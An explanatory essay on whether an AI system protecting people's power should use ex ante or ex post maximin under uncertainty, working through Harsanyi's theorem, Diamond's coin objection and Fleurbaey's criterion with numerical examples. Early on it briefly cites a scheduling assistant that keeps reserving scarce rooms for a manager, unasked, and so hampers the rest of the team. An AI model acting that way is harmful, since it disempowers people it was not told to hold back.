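# Ex ante and ex post maximin: whose power an AI system should protect when outcomes are uncertain

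## Two ways to put the least powerful person first

Ex ante maximin and ex post maximin are two rules for choosing between actions with uncertain results when the aim is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Philosophers and economists have mostly discussed them in terms of income and well-being. An AI system that aims to protect people's power faces the same choice between rules, because it has to act before it knows how its actions will affect each person. "Put the least powerful person first" then has two readings, which can require opposite actions.

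### Power, and the person who has least of it

Here, a person's power is how wide a range of outcomes they can bring about if they choose to, regardless of what they actually want. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) designed an objective based on this kind of power, for a system that works to keep human power high over the long run and forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. They measure power in bits. A person who can choose with certainty among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, so a sure choice between two outcomes is 1 bit, among 16 is 4 bits, and among 1,024 is 10 bits. A person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0 bits. Disempowerment is the loss of all or nearly all of a person's power.

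If an AI system deals with only one person, more power for that person is better than less, but with several people, helping one can reduce another's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, though nobody instructed the assistant to hold them back. A system meant to protect everyone's power therefore needs a way to rank distributions of power across the group.

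Maximin ranks a distribution by the position of the person who has least. For two people, (4, 4) beats (10, 3) because 4 is more than 3. As a principle of justice, it comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls applied it to the life prospects of the worst-off group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* reports that he defined this group as the lowest income class "with the least expectations".

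Maximin considers only the worst-off person, so it ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then, if they are also tied, the third-worst-off, and so on. It therefore ranks (4, 9) higher.

### Averaging first, or taking the minimum first

A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. A deterministic policy picks one fixed action for each situation. A stochastic policy picks actions with set probabilities, so in some situation it might take one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. A realisation is one complete way things may turn out, with nothing left uncertain. The policy and the probabilities of events in the world together determine how probable each realisation is.

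The expected value of a quantity is its average over realisations, each weighted by its probability. If Ann has an even chance of having 10 bits or 0 bits of power, her expected power is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 bits, although she will never actually have 5 bits in either realisation.

To score a policy by its least powerful person one has to take an average over realisations and a minimum over persons, and the order matters. Write pᵢ for the power of person i in a realisation, and E for the expected value under the policy. Then the two scores are

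A = minᵢ E[pᵢ]

B = E[minᵢ pᵢ]

Ex ante maximin ("before the event") compares policies by working out each person's expected power and taking the lowest of these figures. It chooses the policy for which that figure is highest. Ex post maximin ("after the event") takes the lowest power anyone has in each realisation and chooses the policy with the highest average of these minimums. The ex ante figure is the expected power of one person with poor prospects, while the ex post average may include Ann's power in one realisation and Ben's in another.

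In *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2018) states both rules in terms of well-being and calls them the Ex-Ante and the Ex-Post Difference Principle. He reads Rawls as holding the ex ante version. Rawls sometimes leaves the word "expected" out of his principle, but he also writes that the comparisons concern expectations of primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and in one formulation he explicitly mentions the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged.

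Ex post maximin does not guarantee anyone a minimum level, because B is an average of lows and a small chance of a very low figure hardly changes it. Gustafsson distinguishes this rule from Strict Maximin, which scores a policy by the lowest level that anybody has in any possible realisation. In his example, one option gives Alice and Bob 101 each with a probability of 99 percent and 1 each otherwise, while the alternative gives them 2 and 3 for certain. The ex post rule selects the risky option because its lows average 100, compared with 2 for the alternative. The strict rule selects the alternative because the lowest possible level is 2 there and 1 under the risky option.

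Computer scientists add to the confusion by using "ex post" in different senses. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, use it for the expected value of an extreme, as in B. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) uses it only for fairness in every possible outcome and calls the average "expected realised fairness".

To apply leximin ex ante, one lists everybody's expected power from lowest to highest for each option and compares the lists, looking at the second-worst-off person only when the worst-off are level. Gustafsson points out that leximin has no straightforward ex post counterpart, because averaging over realisations requires one number per realisation, and single real numbers cannot represent leximin's ranking.

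### Ann and Ben

Suppose an AI system can help two people, Ann and Ben, in one of three ways. If it favours Ann, she ends up with 10 bits of power and Ben with 0. If it favours Ben, he ends up with 10 and Ann with 0. If it splits its help, each ends up with 4, so the total falls from 10 bits to 8. The system may also choose among these options at random.

| Policy | Ann's expected power | Ben's expected power | A | B |
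|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Favour Ben | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin between favouring Ann and favouring Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Even chance of the split or the coin | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

A system that follows the ex ante rule tosses the coin, because the coin gives each person a better prospect than the split does (5 rather than 4). A system that follows the ex post rule chooses the split, because the coin is certain to leave one of them with no power at all.

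Whether the rules disagree depends on how much the split wastes. Suppose it gives each person s bits. The ex post rule favours the split whenever s is above 0, while the ex ante rule favours it only when s is above 5. The rules therefore conflict only when s is between 0 and 5, where splitting gives both people less in expectation but ensures that neither ends up with 0.

The threshold of 5 depends on the unit being averaged, which is bits in both scores. If the scores instead averaged the number of attainable outcomes, the coin would give Ann an even chance of 1,024 outcomes or 1, a mean of 512.5, and the ex ante rule would favor the split only if it left each person slightly more than 9 bits. So anyone who uses either rule is assuming how much a tenth bit is worth compared with a first.

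Gustafsson uses a case of this kind, comparing an even chance of (5, 1) or (1, 5) with a sure (2, 2). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), which covers systems that pursue several goals at once, compares an even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) with a sure (1, 1). It also offers a practical test for choosing between the orders. If the policy will run many times and the returns add up for the same user, it makes sense to score the expectation. If the result of a single run is what counts, the lottery is the wrong choice because it scores zero on every run.

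The two approaches can differ less if Ann and Ben face their choice every day. Assume that a person's power over a period is the average of their daily power. With one toss a day, the realisation is the whole sequence of tosses. Over two days B is 2.5, because half the time each of them wins once. B rises over longer periods as the wins even out, and from sixteen days on it exceeds the 4 that the daily split gives. Taking strict turns does better still over any even number of days, giving each of them 5 for certain. Much of the disagreement can therefore disappear if losses are short and reversible, but not if disempowerment is permanent, since the loser of the first toss has no later toss to win.

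### Why B is never higher than A

B is never higher than A, either in the table or in general. In every realisation, the lowest power anyone has is no higher than Ann's power. This also holds on average, so the expected lowest power, B, is no higher than Ann's expected power. The same is true for Ben and everyone else, so B is no higher than the lowest of these expected powers, which is A.

The two scores can coincide. Let k be a person whose expected power is lowest, so that A is k's expected power. Then

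A − B = E[pₖ − minᵢ pᵢ]

The quantity in brackets is k's lead over whoever is worst off in the realisation. It is never negative, so it can average zero only if it is zero in every realisation that has some chance of occurring, which means k is worst off, or tied for worst off, in all of them. Conversely, if the same person is worst off in every realisation, B is that person's expected power, and A cannot be higher than that. So A and B are equal exactly when the same person is worst off, or tied for worst off, in every realisation.

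The coin fails this test. Ann leads by 10 bits half the time and by nothing the other half, which gives the gap of 5. With an even chance of (1, 2) or (3, 6), Ann's power varies, but she is behind both times, so both rules give a score of 2. The scores differ only when it is uncertain who will be at the bottom, and uncertainty about how much that person will have is not enough.

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, because the minimum is a concave function (one whose graph bends downwards). For any such function, the average value is at most the value at the average input. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the point for every concave measure of welfare, so the choice of whether to average before or after applying the measure also arises for rules milder than maximin.

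*Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes that a sum of utilities has the same value ex ante and ex post, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Ann and Ben's total is 10 under the coin and 8 under the split, whether the adding or the averaging comes first. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a method of social choice must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality (no available alternative helps someone without hurting someone else) and a linearity condition, which he interprets in terms of judging before or after uncertainty resolves. A concern for the worst off that goes beyond adding up utilities therefore has to give up one of the two conditions. In the Ann and Ben case, the ex post rule gives up Pareto optimality by passing over a coin that improves both people's prospects, and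 the ex ante rule gives up linearity.

### What randomising can add

Suppose the system follows policy π with probability λ and policy π′ otherwise. The draw changes how probable each realisation is. It does not change what anyone has in a given realisation, and so it leaves the lowest power in that realisation where it was. Therefore

B(mixture) = λ B(π) + (1 − λ) B(π′)

which is what it means for B to be linear in the policy's probabilities. An average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. Randomising can therefore never raise B above what the better of the two policies achieves alone, and some deterministic policy always does as well on B as the best stochastic one. Where the system acts many times over, the probabilities in question are those of complete plans.

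The argument takes power levels as given. If living with a system that tosses coins made it harder for Ann to plan, her power in the realisations would be lower, and both scores would need to be recomputed.

For A, each person's expected power is linear in the probabilities, but the minimum of several linear functions is concave:

A(mixture) ≥ λ A(π) + (1 − λ) A(π′)

If the system favours Ann with probability q and Ben otherwise, Ann's expected power is 10q and Ben's is 10(1 − q). A, the lower of the two, rises from 0 at q = 0 to 5 at q = ½ and falls back to 0 at q = 1, while B stays at 0 throughout. Mixing raises A because a different person is worst off under each policy. If the system instead favours Ann with probability q and chooses the split otherwise, Ben is worst off or tied under both policies. His expected power is 4 − 4q, so A falls as q rises.

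*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that under a concave welfare function of expected returns, searching only deterministic policies is insufficient. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how a standard method can fail in a one-state example with three actions. Two of the actions each give 3 per step to a different objective and nothing to the other. The method converts the problem into a weighted sum and correctly computes the best attainable minimum, an average of 1.5 per step, which requires an even random mix of the two actions. But always taking the action with the highest weighted score produces a deterministic policy that serves only one objective, so its minimum is 0. The paper fixes this by adding a regularising term that makes the learned policy stochastic.

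*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* deliberately makes the opposite choice. It compares an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with a sure division that gives each side slightly less than a half, and ranks the sure division higher to avoid counting a policy as fair when it is unfair in every episode. However, the paper finds that expected welfare is the harder of the two to optimise. That is compatible with the linearity of B, because the lower of two running totals is not a sum of step-by-step minimums, and a learner has to keep track of how much each side has received so far.

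A lottery can also be useful for a reason the score doesn't measure, which is that it can remove the incentive to lie. Barak and Talgam-Cohen consider where to put a facility when each person wants it close and may lie about where they live. Suppose two people live 2 units apart. The midpoint is 1 unit from each of them. A coin toss between their two homes puts the facility 0 or 2 units from each person, which is 1 in expectation, but one of them is always 2 units away. The coin toss and the midpoint are therefore equal by the ex ante score, as the coin toss and the split would be for Ann and Ben if the split gave exactly 5 each. By the ex post score, the coin toss is twice as bad. Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that, for any number of people on a line, a coin toss between the leftmost and rightmost reported locations gives nobody a reason to lie and is optimal by the ex ante score. By the ex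 post score, even the best mechanism that gives nobody a reason to lie can be one and a half times as bad as the optimum.

Lotteries are no more useful to the ex post side when it demands a guarantee instead of an average. *Randomized Online Fair Division*, which studies goods that arrive one at a time, proves that if a randomised algorithm secures some level of fairness in every allocation it can produce, then a deterministic algorithm can secure the same level, at least when the sequence of goods does not depend on the random draws. Under ex post maximin, a system that must choose between tossing the coin and giving Ann the 10 bits has no reason to toss it, because both options score 0. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this kind of indifference in a different theory in 1967.

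## Diamond's objection to Harsanyi and the value of a fair chance

Diamond objected to a theorem by fellow economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955) argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that anyone who judges risky choices rationally on behalf of a whole society must rank them by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Diamond's counterexample, which needs only two people and a coin, is also a problem for ex post maximin, which doesn't add up utilities but shares the premise that Diamond rejected.

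### What Harsanyi proved

The theorem concerns lotteries over complete social outcomes, with probabilities that everyone accepts. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three premises:

- Every individual ranks the lotteries as expected utility theory requires. Each outcome has a number, the person's utility, and one lottery ranks above another if its average utility is higher.
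- Society, or whoever judges on its behalf, ranks the lotteries in the same way, with a utility function of its own.
- Society respects unanimity before the uncertainty resolves (ex ante Pareto). If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

It follows that society's utility for a lottery p is

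W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, the weights aᵢ are positive and b is a constant.

The proof is roughly as follows. If each person has the same expected utility under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the Pareto premise society's score can depend only on the list of people's expected utilities. By the premise about society's rationality, the score of an even mixture of two lotteries is the average of their scores. The mixture also averages each person's expected utility. Averaging two lists therefore averages their scores, and only a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant has this property.

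The theorem allows unequal weights, so deriving an unweighted total requires a further assumption of impartiality. The economist Amartya Sen also objected that these utilities only represent people's choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. His objection applies differently to power in bits, which is defined independently of those choices. Suppose that a person's prospect counts as better whenever their expected power is higher, and that everyone has equal weight. Harsanyi's premises then require an AI system to maximise expected total power. In the Ann and Ben case, the system could favour Ann, favour Ben or toss a coin, since each gives a total of 10 bits, but it would never choose the split, which gives 8.

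In *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) points out that egalitarians can read the result as an impossibility theorem, because the premises rule out any aversion to inequality in utilities. Each maximin rule therefore has to break at least one of them. Ex post maximin breaks the Pareto premise, and ex ante maximin breaks the premise about society's rationality, which Diamond attacked.

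### One good and two claimants

Diamond published his objection in a short comment in 1967. In his example, two people have equal claims to an indivisible good. One policy gives it to the first person for certain, which produces the utilities (1, 0). The other policy tosses a coin and produces (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. The utilities add up to 1 in every outcome, so a utilitarian who gives both people equal weight is indifferent between the two policies. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato note that the economist Robert Strotz had already used examples of this kind to raise a paradox about just income distributions, but Diamond used the case to object to Harsanyi.

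In the Ann and Ben example, the case arises if the split is unavailable. The system can then favour Ann, favour Ben or toss a coin. The independence axiom of expected utility theory makes society indifferent among these options. Under this axiom, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when, for any third lottery r and any probability α above 0, a mixture of p and r with probabilities α and 1 − α is at least as good as the same mixture of q and r. The derivation takes four steps.

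1. Ann and Ben have equal claims, so favouring Ann and favouring Ben are equally good.
2. Mix each of these options, half and half, with favouring Ann. By independence, the two mixtures are equally good.
3. Favouring Ann mixed with favouring Ann is just favouring Ann. Favouring Ben mixed with favouring Ann is the coin toss.
4. So the coin toss is exactly as good as favouring Ann outright.

Ex ante Pareto doesn't apply here, because the coin improves Ben's prospects and worsens Ann's. The derivation doesn't sum utilities either. Anyone who thinks the coin is better must either deny that the two outcomes are equally good, which would be partial, or reject independence. Diamond rejected independence, but only for society's ranking, so Ann and Ben could still follow expected utility theory in their own affairs.

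Rejecting independence is not enough to justify preferring a coin toss to favouring Ann. Mongin and Pivato show that a much weaker condition, statewise dominance, also makes the two equally good. If the coin lands heads, both lead to the same outcome. If it lands tails, the outcomes differ only in whether Ann or Ben is favoured, and an impartial judge regards them as equally good. The toss is therefore exactly as good as favouring Ann however the coin lands, so by statewise dominance it is exactly as good overall. Replacing expected utility theory with a more cautious attitude to risk does not change this, as long as the replacement respects dominance and treats Ann and Ben alike.

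Diamond accepts this drawback because he thinks a society indifferent to the coin cares only about final states, not how it reaches them. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) illustrates the appeal of lots with a criminal trial. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because lots put people with equal rights "upon an equal footing" and nothing else could guard against "partiality and oppression". Only the point about equal footing supports Diamond. Someone who sees no value in a chance that comes to nothing can still want a draw to guard against bias, because a biased chooser would produce worse outcomes over time. A draw would also guard against a bias that an AI system's designers have not noticed, whichever maximin rule is right.

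Sen noticed that Diamond's objection also requires a kind of comparison between people that utilitarianism does not. We can add up utilities if we can compare a gain to Ann with a gain to Ben, but to say that Ben is worse off than Ann, we need to compare their levels of utility. Levels of power measured in bits can be compared this way, since 0 bits means the same for both of them.

### Why ex post maximin is open to the same objection

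Because the ex post score B is linear in a policy's probabilities, for any policies P, Q and R

B(αP + (1 − α)R) − B(αQ + (1 − α)R) = α[B(P) − B(Q)]

The third policy doesn't affect the comparison, so the mixtures always rank the same way as P and Q, as the independence axiom requires. Ex post maximin therefore treats Diamond's case exactly as utilitarianism does. Naming Ben as the one to lose his power and drawing lots both score 0. Fleurbaey observes that the same holds for every ex post rule that is impartial between two people, however averse to inequality, because each realisation has one winner and one loser under either policy.

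The system could toss a coin to break a tie, but ex post maximin gives a fair chance no weight, so the smallest difference in outcomes overrides it. Suppose that naming Ben would leave him with 0.01 bits, while a draw would leave the loser with exactly 0. Then B is 0.01 for naming Ben and 0 for the draw, so the rule requires the system to name Ben. Exact ties can also cause trouble, because a program that breaks them by taking the first name on an alphabetical list will favour Ann over Ben, and then over the next person, without ever lowering its score.

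Ex ante maximin prefers the draw, by 5 to 0, but then it breaks independence. Naming Ann and naming Ben both have an A of 0, and mixing each of them half and half with favouring Ann produces scores of 0 and 5. With the split available, the breach is worse, because a strict preference reverses:

| Policy | Ann's expected power | Ben's expected power | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Favour Ann | 10 | 0 | 0 |
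| Even chance of the split or favouring Ben | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Even chance of favouring Ann or favouring Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the ex ante rule, the split beats favouring Ann by 4 to 0. But when each is combined with the same even chance of favouring Ben, the option containing the split loses by 2 to 5. This reversal can make sense under the ex ante rule. Favouring Ann is a bad policy by itself because Ben gets nothing from it, but in the mixture Ben already has good prospects from the other half, so Ann is the one who needs help. Independence rules out this reasoning because it makes the value of what happens in one branch depend on what would have happened in another.

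Ex ante maximin also violates statewise dominance. The coin gives (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails, while the split gives (4, 4) either way. When outcomes are certain, ex ante maximin ranks them by their lowest figure, so it ranks (4, 4) above both (10, 0) and (0, 10). By the rule's own ranking, then, the split is better however the coin lands. Yet the rule selects the coin, because each person's expectation is 5 with the coin and 4 with the split. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists regard statewise dominance as normatively compelling, and that many of those who abandon expected utility theory keep it.

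Diamond's case supports tossing a coin when the possible outcomes are equally good and someone must lose, but not when a sure alternative is better however the coin lands. It is reasonable to rank the split first, the coin second and naming Ben last. Neither rule gives that ranking. Ex post maximin scores the three options 4, 0 and 0, and ex ante maximin scores them 4, 5 and 0. Defending the coin over the split requires another argument, most obviously ex ante Pareto.

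### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi did not accept that someone judging for society may drop independence. In the subtitle of *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1975) asked whether welfare economists have a special exemption from Bayesian rationality. On the Bayesian view, a rational decision maker maximises expected utility, and Harsanyi thought this held for social decisions as much as for private ones. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) called the Bayesian postulates "absolutely inescapable criteria of rationality for policy decisions".

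Sen replied that this begs the question. Both sides accept that choices should be rational, but they disagree about whether rationality requires independence when several people's claims are at stake. Diamond's example tests that requirement, so repeating that the axiom is rational doesn't answer it. Sen's reply seems right about Diamond's own case, where the two outcomes are equally good and the only objection to preferring the coin is that it violates an axiom. It gives less support to ex ante maximin, whose defenders must also justify choosing the coin over a split that turns out better whichever way the coin lands.

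A supporter of ex post maximin also cannot easily borrow Harsanyi's reply. His argument combines independence for society with expected utility for individuals and ex ante Pareto, which together lead to the weighted sum. The supporter therefore has to explain why society must satisfy independence but may violate ex ante Pareto.

Harsanyi also replied that people's genes, families and early circumstances already result from chance, and he asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". On this view, giving the good to Ann outright also involves chance. Before anyone knew who would be Ann and who would be Ben, each had an equal chance of being the lucky one, and a coin toss only adds a second draw.

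Epstein and Segal concede much of this. One of Harsanyi's examples is a policy of redistributing genes at random, and they agree that most people would see no moral gain in it over nature's distribution. In their view, people implicitly judge the policy from a standpoint before birth, from which nature has already held a fair draw. But they take this as a reason to respect an earlier lottery, and it doesn't show that lotteries have no value. In their account, a draw is worthwhile only if the alternatives are still equally good when it is held, and after an earlier draw they may not be. Their account does not determine the date from which to count people's chances.

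That date matters for an AI system. If Ben's chances count from before his birth, his place after Ann on the list may itself be a fair draw, and the system can name him without wronging him. If they count from the moment of choice, he has no chance unless the system gives him one. Ex ante maximin as defined for Ann and Ben takes expectations from the moment of choice. Harsanyi's reply shows that choosing the date is a substantive decision, but it gives no particular reason to choose the earlier one. The reply also requires treating chances over who one is like chances over what happens to one. Mongin and Pivato point to a response by the economist Simon Grant and colleagues, who argue that these are different kinds of lottery and that the same preference axioms should not govern both.

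### Putting the fairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to prefer the coin toss without giving up the axioms. Ben ends up with no power whether he loses a fair draw or the system simply decides against him, but in the second case the system has also treated him unfairly by denying him a chance. These are different outcomes, and a full description should record the difference.

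Suppose that unfair treatment is as bad as losing d bits, where d is above 0. Naming Ben then gives him a value of −d, while losing a fair draw gives him 0. Ex post maximin now scores the split 4, the coin 0 and naming Ben −d. Neither rule could produce this ranking before. The system breaks no axiom. In the four-step derivation above, the coin was a mixture of favouring Ann and favouring Ben. After the redescription it isn't, because those two options include an unfairness that the coin lacks, so independence no longer implies that the coin is equal in value to either of them. The size of d also determines how many bits the system should give up for a fair draw. If naming Ben would leave him with 0.01 bits, the system should still draw lots provided d is more than 0.01.

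The quantity d is not an amount of power, though. Ben has 0 bits of power whether he lost a draw or never had one, so a system that measures only power cannot find the unfairness in the outcomes, however closely it examines his options. Its designers would have to add a separate term and decide how many bits a fair chance is worth.

Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, treats fairness as a property of the procedure. People and society rank procedures for reaching allocations, such as "toss a coin" or "give it to A", rather than the allocations themselves. Expected utility theory applies to lotteries over procedures, but not to the chances that a procedure gives each person. Karni therefore drops the usual assumption that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to any one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Tossing a coin to choose between the procedures "give it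 to A" and "give it to B" can be worse than using the procedure "toss a coin", even though each person's chance is one half in both.

Karni illustrates the difference with an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has two children and one ticket to Disney World. She can toss a coin in another room and announce who gets the ticket, or she can toss it in front of them. Each child's chance is the same either way, but children who heard only the announcement might suspect favouritism.

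Karni's example shows how Harsanyi's theorem survives Diamond's objection. Suppose a procedure gives the good to A with probability α and otherwise to B. A's utility for the procedure is √α and B's is √(1 − α). If α is 1, the two utilities add up to 1. If α is ½, they add up to about 1.41, the highest possible total. Society therefore still maximises a sum of utilities, as Harsanyi wanted, and does so by tossing Diamond's coin. It gains nothing by randomising again over the choice of procedure, because all the fairness is already in the procedure itself.

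In this framework the concern for fairness belongs to the individuals, and Karni proposes a way to test for it. Suppose three patients with equal claims need one kidney. Procedure s gives them chances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, while s′ gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first patient has the same chance under both. If that patient prefers s′ because it treats the other two more equally, then the patient's own preferences include a concern for fair procedures. This approach is less suitable for a system like Heitzig and Potham's, which forms no beliefs about what people want. That system could not learn that Ben values a fair draw. It would have to assume that he does, so the concern for fairness would again come from the designers.

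Two worries apply to redescription in general. The first, which Karni reports that Broome raised himself, is that an outcome's unfairness may depend on what happens in other realisations rather than on what happens in its own. If the coin lands heads and Ben gets nothing, this is fair because he would have got everything on tails. Describing the heads outcome as "fair" therefore includes information about tails. Statewise dominance was supposed to let one judge each realisation separately, but after the redescription one can do so only in form.

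The other worry is that the axioms stop ruling anything out. Fleurbaey notes that one can always save an independence axiom by adding history to the description of consequences, but that the axiom then "loses its bite". Someone with an arbitrary liking for even odds could also satisfy it by describing outcomes finely enough, so the theory needs some limit on which differences between outcomes count. There is a better case for counting whether Ben had a fair chance than for counting most other differences, since people do complain when they are denied one, but that is a moral judgement about fairness that the axioms don't supply.

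There is also a technical difficulty. Expected utility theory assumes a ranking of all lotteries over the outcomes, including those that give one outcome for certain. But the outcome "Ben gets nothing after a fair draw that he could have won" cannot occur for certain, because then he could not have won. The theory therefore relies on comparisons with options that nobody could face.

### What half a chance is worth to one person

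Diamond's preference can also come from how Ann and Ben value their own chances. In the calculations with bits, an even chance of 10 or 0 counted as 5 bits for the person who had it. Suppose instead that this chance is as good for each of them as c bits for certain. Let e be the equally distributed equivalent of (10, 0), the number of bits that would be as good as (10, 0) if both people had it. Tossing the coin is then as good as giving both of them c, by ex ante Pareto, and naming Ben is as good as giving both of them e, by definition. The coin is therefore better than naming Ben exactly when c is greater than e.

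For a utilitarian about bits, e is 5, the average of 10 and 0. If c is also 5, tossing the coin and naming Ben are equally good, which is the result Diamond disliked. In Karni's example, a 50% chance of the good is worth about 0.71 times as much as the good itself, so c would be about 7.1. A utilitarian who adds up people's prospects would then toss the coin even without any aversion to inequality.

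But if people dislike risk, the argument counts against the coin. Some decision theorists hold that a rational person may value a one-half chance of a gain at less than half the value of the gain. If Ann and Ben square the probability, half a chance counts as a quarter, and c is 2.5. The two prospects under the coin then add up to 5, compared with 10 for naming Ben. A utilitarian who respects these attitudes has a reason to avoid the coin, because exposing both people to risk lowers the total. Diamond's preference then requires society to dislike inequality more strongly than individuals dislike risk.

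Maximin is as averse to inequality as a rule can be without favoring outcomes in which everyone has less. Its e for (10, 0) is 0, so ex ante maximin ranks the coin above naming Ben whenever a half chance is worth anything to him. This makes its ranking in Diamond's case robust, but whether it also ranks the coin above the split depends on the numbers. It ranks the split higher whenever s, the number of bits the split gives each person, is more than c. If c is 2.5, it ranks the split of 4 bits each above the coin, and the two maximin rules agree. If c is 7.1, a system following the ex ante rule would toss the coin even when it could give both Ann and Ben 7 bits for certain.

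## The case for judging how people end up

Ann and Ben can each expect 5 bits of power from the coin toss and only 4 from the split. If each went by their own prospects, both would choose the coin toss, but a system that follows ex post maximin would choose the split. The rule therefore violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone a better prospect. Because the rule prefers the split however little power the split gives them, each can lose almost 5 bits of expected power.

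Ex post maximin can overrule a unanimous preference only when it is uncertain who will be worst off under the option that everyone prefers. Suppose that option P gives everyone higher expected power than option Q. Then A, the lowest expected power, is higher for P than for Q. If the same person is worst off under P however things turn out, B equals A for P. B is never higher than A for Q, so P also has the higher B, and so the rule favors P. A defender of the rule has to explain why uncertainty about who will be worst off should make unanimity count for less.

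### Agreement without information

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, answers that people in this position agree only because they lack information. If the coin is going to land heads, Ann will get 10 bits and Ben 0, so Ben would do better with the split, and if it is going to land tails, Ann would. If both knew the result, the loser would prefer the split and the winner would prefer the toss. Welfare economists normally give informed preferences precedence over those that rest on ignorance, and many already discount unanimity that depends on conflicting beliefs. A judge who gives priority to the worse off sides with the loser, against the winner's informed preference and the preference for the toss that both have while uninformed.

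An impartial judge does not need to know how the coin will land, because the only missing fact is whether Ann or Ben loses, and the judge does not care which. In the 2006 draft, Fleurbaey illustrates this with a selection device that has the winner's name written on it. If the name is Ann's, using the device amounts to giving her the prize outright, which an impartial judge considers just as good as giving it to Ben. The judge therefore values the device equally whichever name it carries, and making the name unreadable cannot change that value. Fleurbaey argues that a coin is such a device, since the conditions of the toss determine how it lands.

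He also imagines a judge who knows that Ann will win, while Ann and Ben both believe that a coin will decide. The judge obviously should not defer to their mistaken beliefs. If a coin really does decide, one of them still has false hopes and the other false fears, and the only difference is that the judge doesn't know which is which.

This reasoning supports statewise dominance, the condition that ex ante maximin violates by choosing the coin over the split. Fleurbaey's working paper gives an example of what can go wrong without this condition. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse, and that either way the distribution of well-being will be much worse than without the change. If nobody's expected well-being falls, a rule based only on expected well-being counts the change as harmless, even though both possible outcomes are catastrophic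 by the rule's own standards.

Anyone who accepts the argument and cares about equality has to give up ex ante Pareto. With two people and an impartial judge, dominance makes a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as good as (10, 0) for certain, as it did in Diamond's case. Ex ante Pareto makes the toss as good as (5, 5) for certain, because each person expects 5 either way. So (10, 0) and (5, 5) are equally good, and equality has no value. Fleurbaey concludes that "the one that must go is Pareto". Harsanyi, whose theorem involves the same conflict, keeps Pareto and accepts that equality has no value. Ex ante maximin avoids this conclusion by rejecting the step that equates the toss with (10, 0).

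### The equally distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey turns the argument into a rule by scoring each realisation by its equally distributed equivalent, e, the equal level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. One way to calculate e is to average the square roots of people's power and square the result. For (9, 1), the square roots are 3 and 1, their average is 2, and e is 4. By this measure, 4 bits each would be as good as (9, 1), although the total is 2 bits lower. How much one dislikes inequality determines e. For (9, 1), the ordinary average gives 5, the geometric mean gives 3 and the harmonic mean gives 1.8.

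Under maximin only the lowest figure counts, so e is 1 here and always equals the minimum:

e(p₁, …, pₙ) = minᵢ pᵢ

Fleurbaey's criterion ranks options by the expected value of e. With maximin's e, the score is E[minᵢ pᵢ], which is B.

Averaging e, rather than another measure of social welfare, matters when everyone shares the same risk. Suppose Ann and Ben have an even chance of 9 bits each or 1 bit each, and the alternative is 4.5 bits each for certain. They will be equal whatever happens, and both expect more from the gamble. If the system averaged the square roots without squaring them, the gamble would score 2 and the sure option about 2.12, so the system would overrule them both although there is no inequality to prevent. Averaging e gives the gamble 5 and the sure option 4.5. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2010), the published version of the working paper, describes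 criteria of this form as behaving like ex ante rules when risk creates no inequality, and like ex post rules when the judge knows the final distribution but not who will get what.

Apart from dominance, the derivation of the criterion needs two weak versions of the Pareto principle:

- Weak Pareto for No Risk: among options with certain results, more for everyone is better.
- Weak Pareto for Equal Risk: if everyone ends up at the same level as everyone else in every realisation under both options, the option that gives everyone a higher expectation is better.

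The first condition ensures that every distribution has an e. By dominance, the judge can then replace the distribution in each realisation with e for everyone without changing the value of the option. The option is now a gamble in which everyone gets the same result. Under Weak Pareto for Equal Risk, the judge ranks such gambles by their expected value.

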